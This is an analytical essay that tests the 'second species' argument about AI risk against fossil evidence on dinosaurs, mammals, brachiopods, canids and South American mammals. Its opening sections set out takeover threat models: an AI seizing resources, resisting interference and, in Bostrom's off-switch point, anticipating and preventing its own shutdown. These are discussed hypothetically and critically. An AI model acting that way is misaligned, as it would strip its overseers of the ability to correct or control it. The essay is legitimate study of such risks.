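# What the history of other species can and cannot tell us about catastrophic risk from AI

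## What is the argument from other species?

Many people who fear advanced AI base their argument on how humans have affected other animals. Humans are neither the strongest nor the fastest animals, yet the survival of gorillas, tigers and many other large mammals now depends mainly on what humans decide to do. If people build machines that exceed them in the abilities that gave them this power, humans could end up in the gorillas' position. This is called the second species argument, because humans would become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. People who don't share this fear also cite natural history, pointing out that dinosaurs were powerful and lasted a very long time, and that life continued after them.

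### How its users put it

In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short answer to that year's Edge question, the philosopher Nick Bostrom traced humanity's dominant position to the brain, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. Bostrom's talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015) compares humans with chimpanzees. Pound for pound, Bostrom says, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, but the fate of chimpanzees depends more on humans than on chimpanzees. Once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) exists, humanity's fate may depend on the machine in the same way.

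Bostrom then uses the comparison to answer people who would simply switch the machine off. He asks why chimpanzees and Neanderthals, the extinct close relatives of modern humans, never flicked humanity's off switch, and adds, "They certainly had reasons." His answer is that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would do this much better.

In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". The worry is older than the comparison with gorillas and doesn't depend on it. Russell's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* quotes a 1951 passage, which doesn't mention animals, in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip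 human powers before long and at some stage "to take control".

The name "second species" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) treats it as the same argument as Russell's and tries to state it carefully. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can handle the broad range of tasks humans can.) In the opening essay of the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second and more powerful advanced species, and one conclusion: "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" but still uses it when there is time for only two sentences, as in "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

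The comparison now appears well outside the field. In *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, an essay that mainly criticizes billionaires, Cook (2026) assumes in passing that superintelligence would probably have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders. Cook's claim is about indifference, whereas Bostrom's and Russell's are about power.

### The premises

AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about the future of AI, breaks the reasoning into steps in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. Slightly rearranged, they are:

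1. Humans dominate other animals. Where humans and animals want the same land, for example, humans tend to get it.
2. Humans dominate because their cognitive abilities are superior.
3. AI will surpass humans in those abilities.
4. Therefore humans will lose control over the future to AI.

AI Impacts also concludes that the future would then lose most of its value. Supporting this separate claim requires a reason to think that whatever AI did with the future would be bad.

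Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The argument depends most on the second, which is open to doubt because elephants, for example, are much cleverer than moths but do not dominate them. The third is a forecast about technology, and no fact about gorillas or dinosaurs can confirm or refute it. Natural history can help us assess the second premise and the step from there to the conclusion.

That step has a gap, because superior ability gives one party the means to push another aside, but the four lines above don't explain why AI would do so. Ngo fills the gap by defending four more specific claims: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with human ones, and that such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. In the engineering sense, an AI agent is a program that acts,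 observes the result and chooses its next action accordingly, usually with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Ngo means something more ambitious, a system that pursues its own aims over long periods.

Ngo also ranks the four claims by confidence, assuming for each that the earlier ones hold, with the claim about intelligence first and the claim about goal-pursuing agents last. This ranking matters a lot for the animal comparison because animals already have drives. Nobody needs to argue that a gorilla, or a human, wants to stay alive. In Ngo's account, human success required a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence, so a reader who pictures AI as a species has accepted the weakest of the four claims without noticing.

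Russell argues for the missing drive without relying on animals. He expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire physical and computing resources and to defend itself against interference, since both help with nearly any objective. The general thesis that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means is called instrumental convergence. If it is true, it supports much of what the comparison with other species assumed, but if it is false, superior cognition alone does not lead to the argument's conclusion.

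### Two replies that pull against each other

Some people accept the comparison between AI and a powerful new species but find it reassuring. They argue that life forms more powerful than their neighbours have appeared many times, that this is a normal event in the history of life, and that none of them brought general ruin. Dinosaurs, for example, were the dominant large land animals for well over a hundred million years, yet other creatures lived alongside them, and life continued after most dinosaurs died out.

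The other reply rejects the comparison because AI has makers, whereas species are the product of natural selection, in which heritable traits spread without anyone choosing them when their bearers leave more copies of themselves. Carlsmith, while comparing AI to arriving aliens, concedes in a parenthesis that "we get to build the aliens in question". But the word "build" makes the extent of the makers' control sound clearer than it is. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* describes training as a process in which developers start from a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want. Developers choose the direction, but they do not write the resulting mechanism or understand it the way an engineer understands a bridge.

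People often argue both that species are a misleading model for AI and that the dinosaurs' long, seemingly harmless reign is reassuring. These replies conflict, because the dinosaurs can only reassure us if species can teach us something about AI. Anyone who accepts that must also treat the gorillas as evidence.

### Four outcomes under one word

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains about the phrase in that title, which belongs to Samuel Marks, and asks what could possibly be similarly bad to extinction. It is a fair complaint, and it applies to "catastrophe" as well. Comparisons with other species slide between four outcomes:

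- Extinction of one species: its last member dies, as happened to the Neanderthals.
- Mass extinction: a large share of all species, across the whole planet, dies out within a geologically short time.
- Loss of control: a species lives on, but another one settles what happens to it.
- Decline in numbers: a species shrinks, perhaps drastically, and survives.

In this debate, an existential catastrophe means either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. This answers Benthall's question, though people may disagree about whether losing control is as bad as extinction. Loss of control need not involve mass death. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts the inability to set or reset goals as one way of losing control, and people could be in that condition while well fed and numerous.

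Most versions of the second species argument require only loss of control, not extinction. Russell's gorilla problem, Ngo's fourth claim and the AI Impacts conclusion are all about loss of control. Bostrom's line about the off switch mentions both chimpanzees, which still exist, and Neanderthals, which do not. Neither could stop humans, so this comparison also supports loss of control and leaves extinction open. Cook's example of ants fits neither outcome well, because people kill ants without a thought, yet ants remain abundant.

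Extinction is a stronger conclusion and needs more support than the example of gorillas can give, since gorillas still exist. In *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Their key points for this conclusion concern how capable such systems would become and what goals they would pursue.

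Gorillas are not doing well, however. The Cross River gorilla, a West African subspecies, declined by 60% over about 320 years, according to a model reported by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology (2011), and probably fewer than 300 remained in 2011. The subspecies has lost nearly all control over its future, but it has not gone extinct, and this difference affects what we can infer from its history.

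None of the alarmed versions of the argument depends on a mass extinction. Life did go on after the dinosaurs died out, but it could also go on after humans had died out or lost control of their future. The dinosaur reply therefore addresses a fear that Bostrom, Russell and Ngo did not express.

### How an argument by analogy works

All these arguments have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives it in three lines. A source case resembles a target case in certain known respects; the source case has some further feature; therefore the target case has that feature too, or one like it. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, laid such arguments out in two columns. Likenesses and differences run across the table, from one case to the other. Causes run down it, within each case. The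 gorilla version looks like this:

| | Source case: humans and gorillas | Target case: AI and humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likeness | Humans have far greater cognitive abilities than gorillas | AI would have far greater cognitive abilities than humans (premise 3) |
| Difference | Gorillas had no hand in making humans | Humans build and train AI |
| Not known | Humans have drives that natural selection gave them | What AI would pursue, if anything |
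| Causal link | Cognition gave humans tools, farming and large numbers, and with them power over gorillas | Cognition would have to give AI power over people who may resist |
| Inference | The gorillas' fate depends on humans | Humanity's fate would depend on AI |

Humans move from the stronger party in one column to the weaker party in the other. What we know about humans as a dominant species is therefore not direct evidence of how they would fare as a dominated one.

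The number of likenesses does not determine how strong an analogy is, because some likenesses have no bearing on the conclusion. Bartha repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

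Hesse's remedy was to examine how the features within each case relate to one another. The shared features must be causally related to the outcome in the source case, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. The target must also not be known to lack any property that was essential to the outcome in the source. Hesse also required observable similarities between the two cases, a condition that Bartha thinks is too narrow. The causal condition is a bit strict, because a strong correlation can sometimes support an analogy before anyone knows the cause. It is still right to ask about causes when comparing other species with AI, because there is no series of past AI takeovers from which to get a correlation.

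In pharmacology, an analogy once led to a correct prediction. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann was testing compounds against spasms when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. The two drugs also had similar chemical structures, so Schaumann guessed that meperidine might relieve pain as well, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this. Thomas Reid had also used an analogy in 1785, when he argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they too orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected Reid's argument because people knew so little about what else might matter to life. Susan Stebbing, a later logician, judged it less harshly because Reid's conclusion was so modest.

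Stebbing's point applies here too. An analogy may aim to show only that an idea deserves investigation, or it may aim to show that the idea is probable, which is much harder. Carlsmith and Ngo mostly aim for the first. Ngo borrows a comparison from Russell in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the century. Even people who doubt the message, or doubt that the aliens are hostile, ought to prepare, but the comparison can't tell them how probable disaster is.

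Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema, so the strength of an analogy depends on the particular facts of each case. For a case from natural history, we can identify the relevant facts by asking three questions.

1. What caused the outcome? That the gorillas declined while cleverer humans spread is not yet a cause. The Max Planck researchers name habitat destruction and hunting as the probable ones, and one has to show how cognition led to those. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, makes a similar demand of the target case: say what the machine can accomplish, and how this becomes power over people who may oppose it.

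2. Does that cause carry over to AI? Humans cleared forest because they needed food and timber. AI needs neither, though it does need electricity, land for data centres and hardware, and if instrumental convergence is right it would seek more of them. A cause can carry over in a changed form, or only under conditions that people are able to prevent.

3. Did someone pick the case because of its outcome? Gorillas and Neanderthals come to mind because they fared badly beside humans. Rats and pigeons have thrived beside humans, and they rarely appear in essays on AI risk. The dinosaurs owe their place in the reassuring reply to the same habit, since people who cite them already know that life went on. To say how often a weaker species comes to grief, one would need a reference class, meaning a set of past cases chosen without regard to how they ended, and a handful of famous animals is not one.

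## What do the rise and fall of the dinosaurs show?

Palaeontologists have argued for decades about how the dinosaurs became dominant, how much their dominance limited other animals, and how well they were doing when it ended. The answers affect how much their history should reassure us about AI.

The oldest undisputed dinosaur fossils are a little over 230 million years old and come from the Triassic period. These early dinosaurs were small, slender and rare compared with other animals (Popular Science, *Dinosaurs survived one mass extinction, but then their luck ran out*). By 200 million years ago, around the start of the Jurassic period, dinosaurs dominated ecosystems across the world (Tanner 2024, *Faeces and vomit record the rise of dinosaurs*). All of them except the birds died out in the Cretaceous–Palaeogene (K–Pg) extinction 66 million years ago, so their dominance lasted roughly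 135 million years. Popular accounts often say 160 to 180 million years because they count from the dinosaurs' first appearance.

### How the dinosaurs got to the top

The older explanation for the dinosaurs' rise was competitive displacement, in which one group declines because another takes the resources it needs. Dinosaurs walked on upright legs and may have breathed or kept warm more efficiently than other reptiles, so many palaeontologists assumed that dinosaurs had outcompeted their rivals.

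The palaeontologist Michael Benton argued against this explanation in a 1983 paper in the *Quarterly Review of Biology*. He estimated how common different reptiles were in successive fossil beds, and found that dinosaurs became dominant only after several older groups had disappeared. Biologists call it opportunistic replacement when one group spreads into room left by another that declined for unrelated reasons. In a later account for the Geological Society, Benton described two such openings for the dinosaurs. An extinction about 228 million years ago removed about 35% of living families, and plant-eating dinosaurs took over the ecological roles of the animals that had gone. Meat-eating and armoured dinosaurs expanded quickly only after a much bigger extinction about 200 million years ago, which killed at least half of the species known from that time.

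Between those two extinctions, the dinosaurs shared the land with the crurotarsans, the branch of reptiles that includes crocodiles. Crurotarsans included giant predatory rauisuchians, long-snouted phytosaurs and armoured, plant-eating aetosaurs. If dinosaurs were simply better animals, they should have been gaining on these rivals well before the second extinction.

Brusatte, Benton and colleagues (2008), in *Superiority, competition, and opportunism in the evolutionary radiation of dinosaurs*, checked whether they were. They measured how widely skeletons differed within each group (disparity) and how fast individual skeletal features changed along the branches of the family tree (the rate of character evolution). The data covered 437 features in 64 species, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Luck gave dinosaurs their edge*. Crurotarsans had about twice the disparity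 of dinosaurs, and the rates of change in the two groups were indistinguishable. A companion paper, *The first 50 million years of dinosaur evolution*, also found the crurotarsans significantly more varied.

Dinosaurs and crurotarsans, the group that includes crocodiles, overlapped for 30 million years. Brusatte said that anyone watching the Triassic who had to name the future rulers "would have identified the crurotarsans, not dinosaurs." The end-Triassic extinction then killed every crurotarsan lineage except a few crocodiles, while most kinds of dinosaur survived. In a University of Bristol release, Brusatte and his colleagues said they suspected the reason was "nothing more than luck, plain and simple."

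Kevin Padian, a dinosaur palaeontologist at Berkeley, thought this conclusion unwarranted. "Good luck isn't an evolutionary force," he told Scientific American, adding that extinctions aren't random and that dinosaurs may have had a competitive edge. Padian has a point about the word "luck", because something about dinosaurs presumably did help them survive. But a trait that helps an animal survive a volcanic catastrophe need not help it compete for food in ordinary times, and competitive displacement requires that second kind of advantage. The disparity measured in 2008 is also only indirect evidence about who was outcompeting whom, because a group can have many body plans and still be losing to its competitors.

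Later work suggests some advantages the dinosaurs may have had. *Climatic controls on the ecological ascendancy of dinosaurs* (Dunne, Farnsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that the early relatives of the long-necked dinosaurs kept to cooler regions and moved into warmer ones during the Early Jurassic, and that climatic change helped them become abundant worldwide. Diet may have mattered as well. The study that Tanner discusses, by Qvarnström and colleagues, used more than 500 pieces of fossil faeces, vomit and gut contents from south-central Poland to work out which animals ate what. They concluded that dinosaurs took over in steps. Late in the Triassic, the climate changed the vegetation, and large plant-eating dinosaurs with broad diets replaced other plant-eaters. If that is right, the dinosaurs did have an advantage, but it came from a change in their environment.

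It is hard to check how far the Polish sequence holds elsewhere. The 2025 review *New frontiers in dinosaur exploration* notes that many fossil-bearing rocks on either side of the Triassic–Jurassic boundary are poorly dated, which limits what anyone can say about the extinction's effect on dinosaurs.

*An early burst of skeletal evolution at the origin of dinosaurs* (Brownstein and Griffin, 2026) estimates from anatomical data that dinosaurs arose 250 to 240 million years ago, about 10 million years before the first certain fossils. That would put their origin soon after the end-Permian extinction of 252 million years ago, the worst known. Their skeletons then diversified in a burst that peaked early in the Late Triassic. *Dinosaurs May Have Emerged Earlier Than Thought* (Knudson, 2026) reports Brownstein's view that some two million years of heavy rain helped by shrinking the desert belt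 in the middle of Pangaea so that animals could cross it.

No undisputed dinosaur fossil dates from that time. The nearest candidates are the silesaurs, mostly knee-high reptiles that some specialists count as early dinosaurs and others as close relatives. Smithsonian Magazine's *An Asteroid Ended the Age of the Dinosaurs* describes two decades of disagreement about them, much of it over how to score details of hips, jaws and thigh bones. Counting silesaurs as dinosaurs would move the date of the oldest known dinosaurs back to as much as 240 million years ago.

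In *Dawn of the dinosaurs demonstrates early diversification bursts*, Sookias, Pradelli and colleagues (2026) studied archosauromorphs, the larger group that includes dinosaurs and crocodiles. They estimated how often lineages split and how often they died out, using the first and last known dates of 410 species instead of a family tree. New species appeared quickly at first, then less and less often. From the late Permian to the Early Jurassic, the splitting rate fell by about 43%, while the extinction rate rose by about 10%.

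The fall in new species is what one would expect if empty niches were filling up. The paper's preferred explanation for the rise in extinctions doesn't require any species to be better than another. If a region can support only so many animals, more species means fewer animals in each, and small populations are more likely to die out by chance. There was also no clear link between body size, estimated from thigh bones, and the rate at which species appeared or died out. So size, which is most of what people have in mind when they call dinosaurs mighty, doesn't seem to explain why the group multiplied. One check gave a much more jagged curve than the main analysis, so I wouldn't rely on the smoothness of the decline.

 

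The dinosaurs are still not a good example for the second species argument, which depends on cases where superior ability caused the displacement. Most of the evidence suggests that dinosaurs filled space others had vacated. This does not show that superior ability never displaces anyone, or that AI would need the same luck. People like to see evolution as progress, Benton said, in the way that a Ford Taurus is demonstrably better than a Model T, and the dinosaurs show that this is a mistake. But AI systems are more like the cars, because developers test new versions and keep the ones that perform better. There is therefore no reason to expect a new AI system to be merely as good as what it replaces.

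### Mammals beside the dinosaurs

The first mammals, or their very close relatives, appeared in the Late Triassic, not long after the first dinosaurs. They lived alongside dinosaurs until the asteroid struck, and the reassuring reply depends heavily on this long coexistence.

Mammals stayed small while the dinosaurs were alive. One of the largest known, *Repenomamus giganticus* from the Cretaceous of China, weighed perhaps 12 to 14 kilograms, about as much as a badger, and most were closer in size to a shrew or a rat. In a 2010 paper in *Science*, Felisa Smith and colleagues found that the maximum size of land mammals rose steeply after the dinosaurs disappeared and levelled off about 40 million years ago, by which time some weighed many tonnes. This timing is good evidence that dinosaurs had kept mammals from evolving to large sizes.

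Within that limit the mammals diversified a good deal. *Repenomamus* ate dinosaurs. In 2005 Yaoming Hu and colleagues described a specimen with the bones of a young *Psittacosaurus*, a plant-eating dinosaur, where its stomach had been. Fossils from Jurassic rocks in China include *Castorocauda*, a swimming relative of the mammals with a beaver-like tail, and *Volaticotherium*, which glided on a flap of skin. Gregory Wilson and colleagues found in 2012 that the multituberculates, a group of rodent-like mammals, began to evolve a wider range of sizes and diets at least 20 million years before the dinosaurs' extinction. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) gives the traditional picture of the mammals of the time as small, nocturnal insect-eaters, which fits only some of them.

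Dinosaurs may not have been the mammals' main obstacle. Neil Brocklehurst and colleagues argued in 2021 that the early relatives of today's placentals and marsupials evolved within tighter limits than other mammals of the dinosaur era. Those limits loosened millions of years after the K–Pg extinction, as the other mammal groups were declining. The change appeared even in mammals under 100 grams, which are unlikely to have competed with dinosaurs. So dinosaurs probably kept mammals small, while competition from other mammals probably explains some of the other limits.

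All this supports the claim that a dominant group can leave room for others. The room was limited, though, and for 135 million years no mammal lived as a large land animal. Mammals also survived only as a group, whose many species kept appearing and dying out. No single mammal species lasted through the whole period. Humanity is one species, so we can infer much less about its prospects from the survival of mammals than it seems.

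### The asteroid and the survivors

The asteroid, about six miles (ten kilometres) wide, struck what is now Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula and left the Chicxulub crater. Black (2025) reports in *New evidence reveals dinosaurs were thriving* that 75% of Earth's species died out. Many of the deaths probably came after the impact, when dust, soot and sulphur in the air blocked sunlight and plants stopped growing.

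Such conditions would help explain which animals survived. In the studies that Klotz collects, survivors tended to be small, eat a broad diet, burrow or live in water, and have a flexible metabolism. Small animals need less food. Animals that can eat seeds, insects or dead matter can survive when green plants die off, and a burrow or a river offers some shelter. Mammals that did not live in trees were more likely to survive than those that did.

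*Rates of Dinosaur Body Mass Evolution*, a 2014 paper, traces 170 million years of continuing ecological innovation in the dinosaur lineage that led to the surviving birds. Small size alone was not enough for a dinosaur to survive, since small dinosaurs outside that lineage also died out.

Klotz also cites the palaeontologist David Jablonski, who found that traits that help in ordinary times, including competitive ability, may be useless or even harmful in a mass extinction. The most consistent advantage for a group during a mass extinction is a wide geographic range.

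Mammals also suffered heavy losses. In 2016, Nicholas Longrich and colleagues counted fossil mammal species from North America and found that only four of 59 survived the extinction. Mammals benefited from it in the sense that descendants of the few survivors later took over ecological roles that dinosaurs had filled.

Researchers still disagree about whether the dinosaurs were already in decline when they died out. In 2016 Manabu Sakamoto and colleagues argued that they had been declining for tens of millions of years, because new species were no longer appearing as fast as existing ones went extinct. In 2025 Andrew Flynn and colleagues provided evidence against a decline by redating a fossil-rich rock unit in New Mexico that some earlier work had put at about 70 million years old.

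Science News' *Dinosaurs were thriving before the asteroid hit, new analysis suggests* explains how the team dated the rock. The thin layer of clay that normally marks the impact seems to be missing at the site, so the team combined two other clues. Magnetic minerals showed that the rock formed while Earth's magnetic field was reversed. The field had reversed several times in the late Cretaceous, so the team narrowed the choice by argon dating crystals in the rock, the youngest of which were 66.38 million years old. The dinosaurs there therefore lived within the last 380,000 years before the impact, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research uncovers last surviving dinosaurs in New Mexico*, while Black says about 340,000.

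They included *Alamosaurus*, a long-necked plant-eater that could exceed 80 feet (24 metres) and 30 tons. *Alamosaurus* was absent from Hell Creek, a formation of similar age in Montana, Wyoming and the Dakotas, which also had different duck-billed dinosaurs. Flynn's team thinks temperature separated the two communities. A continent with distinct regional communities looks healthier than one with the same few species everywhere, and Flynn concludes, "Without this impact, they weren't on their way out."

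Sakamoto welcomes the new dates but doesn't think they rule out a decline. Both sites are in western North America, so they can't represent the whole world. Sakamoto also worries that, across the dinosaur family tree, species that died out were replaced by similar ones, such as one horned dinosaur by another, and never by animals that lived in a new way. A local community could flourish while that was happening. Zanno (2025), in *Dinosaur diversity before the asteroid*, a commentary on Flynn's paper, reports broad agreement that the asteroid finally killed off the dinosaurs, but treats whether they were already vulnerable as an open question.

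The answer has limited bearing on AI. A decline over tens of millions of years would not help people living under a dominant AI. If Flynn is right, the dinosaurs' dominance showed no sign of ending until an asteroid struck. Mammals and other weaker animals did not bring the dinosaurs down on either view.

### Which part does AI play?

Unlike the gorilla problem, which is associated with Russell, the reassuring comparison with dinosaurs has no standard author. Most writers who mention dinosaurs in discussions of technology use them to make other points. Klotz treats the dinosaurs' size as an asset that became a liability, and suspects that general intelligence could become one too, for both humans and AI. *Transition Processes in Technological Systems* uses the dinosaurs' extinction to illustrate how a crisis can create an opportunity for a new technology.

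Without a standard text, the reassuring version rarely specifies who is who. The choice makes a great deal of difference:

| AI is | Humans are | What happened to the animals | What it would mean for humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dinosaurs | The mammals | Mammals stayed small for over 100 million years, then spread after the asteroid | Survival in a minor position, until something else removes AI |
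| The early dinosaurs | The crurotarsans | A varied, successful group lost its place in an extinction that the newcomers survived | AI takes over after a disaster that hits humans harder |
| The asteroid | The dinosaurs | A dominant group died out, along with about three quarters of all species | Sudden extinction, whatever humanity's past success |
| The later mammals | The dinosaurs | Mammals inherited the room that the asteroid had cleared | AI inherits the world after something else has destroyed humanity |

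The claim that powerful creatures have come and gone without an apocalypse depends on the first row, because in the other three humans take the place of the animals that lost. Even the first row shows only that powerful creatures have arrived without an apocalypse. The dinosaurs' extinction was a catastrophe for them and for most other species, including nearly all the North American mammal species in Longrich's count. It looks harmless to us partly because we descend from the survivors. Martindale (2023), in *Consider the Dinosaur*, an essay that discusses Black's book on the impact, calls humans "the lucky beneficiaries of an unprecedented tragedy".

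The first row is also a weak analogy because the dinosaurs' dominance had a different cause. Their large bodies gave them the large-animal roles but left the small ones open to mammals, since a ten-tonne animal can't live on beetles. AI's power would not come from body size, so we have no similar reason to expect it to leave gaps that humans could live in. Dinosaurs also could not foresee that mammals might one day become a threat and act together to prevent it, whereas Bostrom's point about the off switch was that a more intelligent party would do exactly that. Even if the analogy held, humans would survive but lose control, and a permanent loss of control already counts as an existential catastrophe.

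The asteroid row isn't strong grounds for alarm either, since the asteroid was chosen because it is famous for causing extinction. Nobody built it, and nobody could have tested it, delayed it or decided against it. The fossils do show that a group can flourish shortly before it disappears, so humanity's success so far is weak evidence of safety. But they give no reason to think that AI would be as large a shock as the asteroid.

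The two rows about inheritance get less attention. They don't assume, as both sides usually do, that AI would have to overpower people. A war or a pandemic could do the damage instead, leaving the world to machines that kept running. Those machines would have to maintain their own power stations and replace their own hardware without human help. Whether they could is an engineering question, and Triassic fossils provide no evidence about it.

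Some people find consolation in the last row. The asteroid made way for mammals and eventually for humans, so they reason that humanity's disappearance might make way for a higher form of mind. Whether that would be a good trade is a question of values, and anyone who offers it as comfort concedes that humans would be gone.

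## How often do newly arrived species wipe out established ones?

We need more than a few famous examples to estimate how often established species lose out to newcomers. No unbiased list of arrivals covers the whole history of life, but biologists have two partial substitutes. They have re-examined well-known fossil cases in which one group seemed to outcompete another, to check whether it did. They have also counted how many of the species that people move around the world go on to spread.

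### Clams and brachiopods

Brachiopods are two-shelled sea animals that look, live and feed much like clams but belong to a separate branch of the animal kingdom. They were the more diverse group until the end-Permian extinction, and clams have been more diverse since. The naturalist Louis Agassiz argued that clams were superior. Textbooks later used the change as the standard example of competitive displacement, in which clams slowly gained while brachiopods declined.

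In *Clams and brachiopods* (1980), Gould and Calloway counted genera (groups of closely related species) through time to test whether clams had crowded out brachiopods. If they had, brachiopods should have done badly when clams did well. Instead, the two groups tended to rise and fall together both before and after the extinction, even when the long-term trend in each group was removed. The extinction caused the switch from brachiopods to clams because it hit brachiopods hard and clams lightly. Afterwards, clams kept increasing and brachiopods held steady.

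Some of that rising and falling together may be an illusion, because palaeontologists find more fossils of everything from periods where more rock survives. A steady count can also hide how quickly a group is losing and replacing its members.

In *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023) dealt with the second problem by estimating how often lineages appeared and died out. During the end-Permian extinction, brachiopods died out at almost double the rate of bivalves (clams and their relatives), and several major brachiopod subgroups disappeared entirely. The surviving subgroups began to recover about two million years later than the bivalves. By the later Jurassic, these subgroups were as diverse as they had been before the extinction, although the sea floor was by then full of bivalves. Guo and colleagues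 think very warm oceans after the extinction also favoured the bivalves. They conclude that the two groups were not competitors over these long timescales.

### Dogs and cats

Competition does seem to have mattered for the dogs of North America. The dog family arose there about 40 million years ago and peaked at more than 30 species on the continent about 22 million years ago. Only nine live there now. Two of the family's three main subfamilies, the Hesperocyoninae and the Borophaginae (or "bone crushers"), are extinct.

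In *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids* (2015), Daniele Silvestro and colleagues looked for the cause. They used some 1,500 fossil finds from 120 dog species and 744 from 115 species in five other carnivore families, including cats and bears, according to *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid lineages* (Alisson, 2015). They estimated when each species appeared and disappeared, then checked whether the pattern among dogs followed the climate, the dogs' body size or the number of competing species.

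Competition explained more of the extinctions than climate or body size did. As cat species multiplied in North America, extinction rates rose in both of the lost dog subfamilies, and up to 40 dog species may have died out as a result. According to HeritageDaily's *Competition from the ancestors of cats drove the extinction of many species* (2015), cats had a strongly negative effect on the survival of ancient dogs, but dogs had no such effect on cats. The researchers guess that cats were more efficient hunters.

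The cats apparently did not affect the third subfamily, which includes every living dog, wolf and fox, probably because it filled a different ecological niche. The bone crushers also seem to have harmed the Hesperocyoninae, another subfamily of dogs, by evolving larger bodies and coming into competition with them. The cats' displacement of the bone crushers was extremely slow. On Alisson's dates, it took some 16 million years, from the arrival of cats about 20 million years ago to the extinction of the last bone crushers about 4 million years ago.

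Those dates are not settled. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* puts the arrival of cats at about 10 million years ago. If that is right, cats came too late to explain why the Hesperocyoninae were dying out faster between 20 and 10 million years ago. According to the same paper, researchers cannot infer competition just from one group rising as another falls. They also need evidence that the animals used similar resources.

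Tiago Quental, who worked on the 2015 study, has since helped develop a more direct measure of competition, which combines how far dog species overlapped in time and place with how similar their teeth and bodies were. *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation* (Graciotti, Porto and colleagues, 2025) is part of this work. In an earlier version of the analysis, the only effect of competition among dogs was to slow the appearance of new species while the family was first expanding. The measure covers only dogs, so it does not overturn the result about cats. But the finding suggests that competition can slow the appearance of new species without wiping out existing ones.

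### When North and South America met

North and South America had been separate for tens of millions of years when the Isthmus of Panama joined them. Mammals crossed in both directions, a few from about 10 million years ago and most within the last 2.5 million. Many more northern groups ended up in the south than southern groups in the north, and almost half of South America's present mammals have northern ancestors. For a long time, the usual explanation was that northern mammals were better competitors.

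Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, used nearly 20,000 fossil finds to compare four explanations: that northern mammals crossed more readily, that they multiplied faster after crossing, that southern natives died out more, and that the north had more kinds of mammal to begin with.

Crossing rates were about the same in both directions, and immigrants did no better in the south than in the north. The difference was that natives died out faster in the south. In the Pliocene, between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, native genera died out at a rate of 0.32 per genus per million years in South America, against 0.18 in North America. The number of native genera fell by 52% in the south and 25% in the north. That left the south with about half as many native genera as the north when the exchange peaked, and so fewer that could cross.

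Much of the loss in South America came before the main wave of arrivals. South America had about as many immigrant genera as North America until the end of the Pliocene, and only then did its number rise fourfold. On the Pampas of Argentina, 37% of genera and 53% of species died out around 3.3 million years ago, soon after a meteorite impact and while the climate was becoming cooler and drier. Carrillo and colleagues can't date the extinctions precisely enough to rule out the immigrants as a cause, and most of their fossils come from the temperate south, so the history of the tropics may differ.

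The South American sabre-tooth, *Thylacosmilus atrox*, weighed about 117 kilograms. It belonged to the sparassodonts, relatives of the marsupials and the continent's main mammal predators before carnivores arrived from the north. Sabre-toothed cats of the genus *Smilodon* later lived in South America too, so it was natural to suppose that the cats had driven *Thylacosmilus* out.

Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, checked whether *Thylacosmilus* is likely to have met the cats *Smilodon populator* and *Smilodon fatalis*. They used the temperature and rainfall at the places where fossils of each have been found to score how far their climate ranges overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). *Thylacosmilus* scored only 0.10 with *S. populator*. It scored 0.34 with *S. fatalis*, but *Thylacosmilus* lived only in Argentina, where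 nobody has found *S. fatalis*. It probably didn't live alongside either cat. However, the main comparison included only 12 finds of *Thylacosmilus*, so its real range may have been wider.

Evidence from the rest of the group supports the same conclusion. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators* (2022), found that the diversity of the northern carnivores had no effect on how fast sparassodont species appeared or died out. Sparassodont extinction rates had risen by about 16 million years ago, at least seven million years before the first northern carnivores arrived. Liow and Quental (2025), in *Biotic interactions and their consequences for macroevolution*, judge that the rise of the Andes, changes in temperature and sea level, and changes in prey explain the decline better than competition does. The large cats and dogs that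 came later were probably opportunistic replacements, like the early dinosaurs, taking over roles that were already empty.

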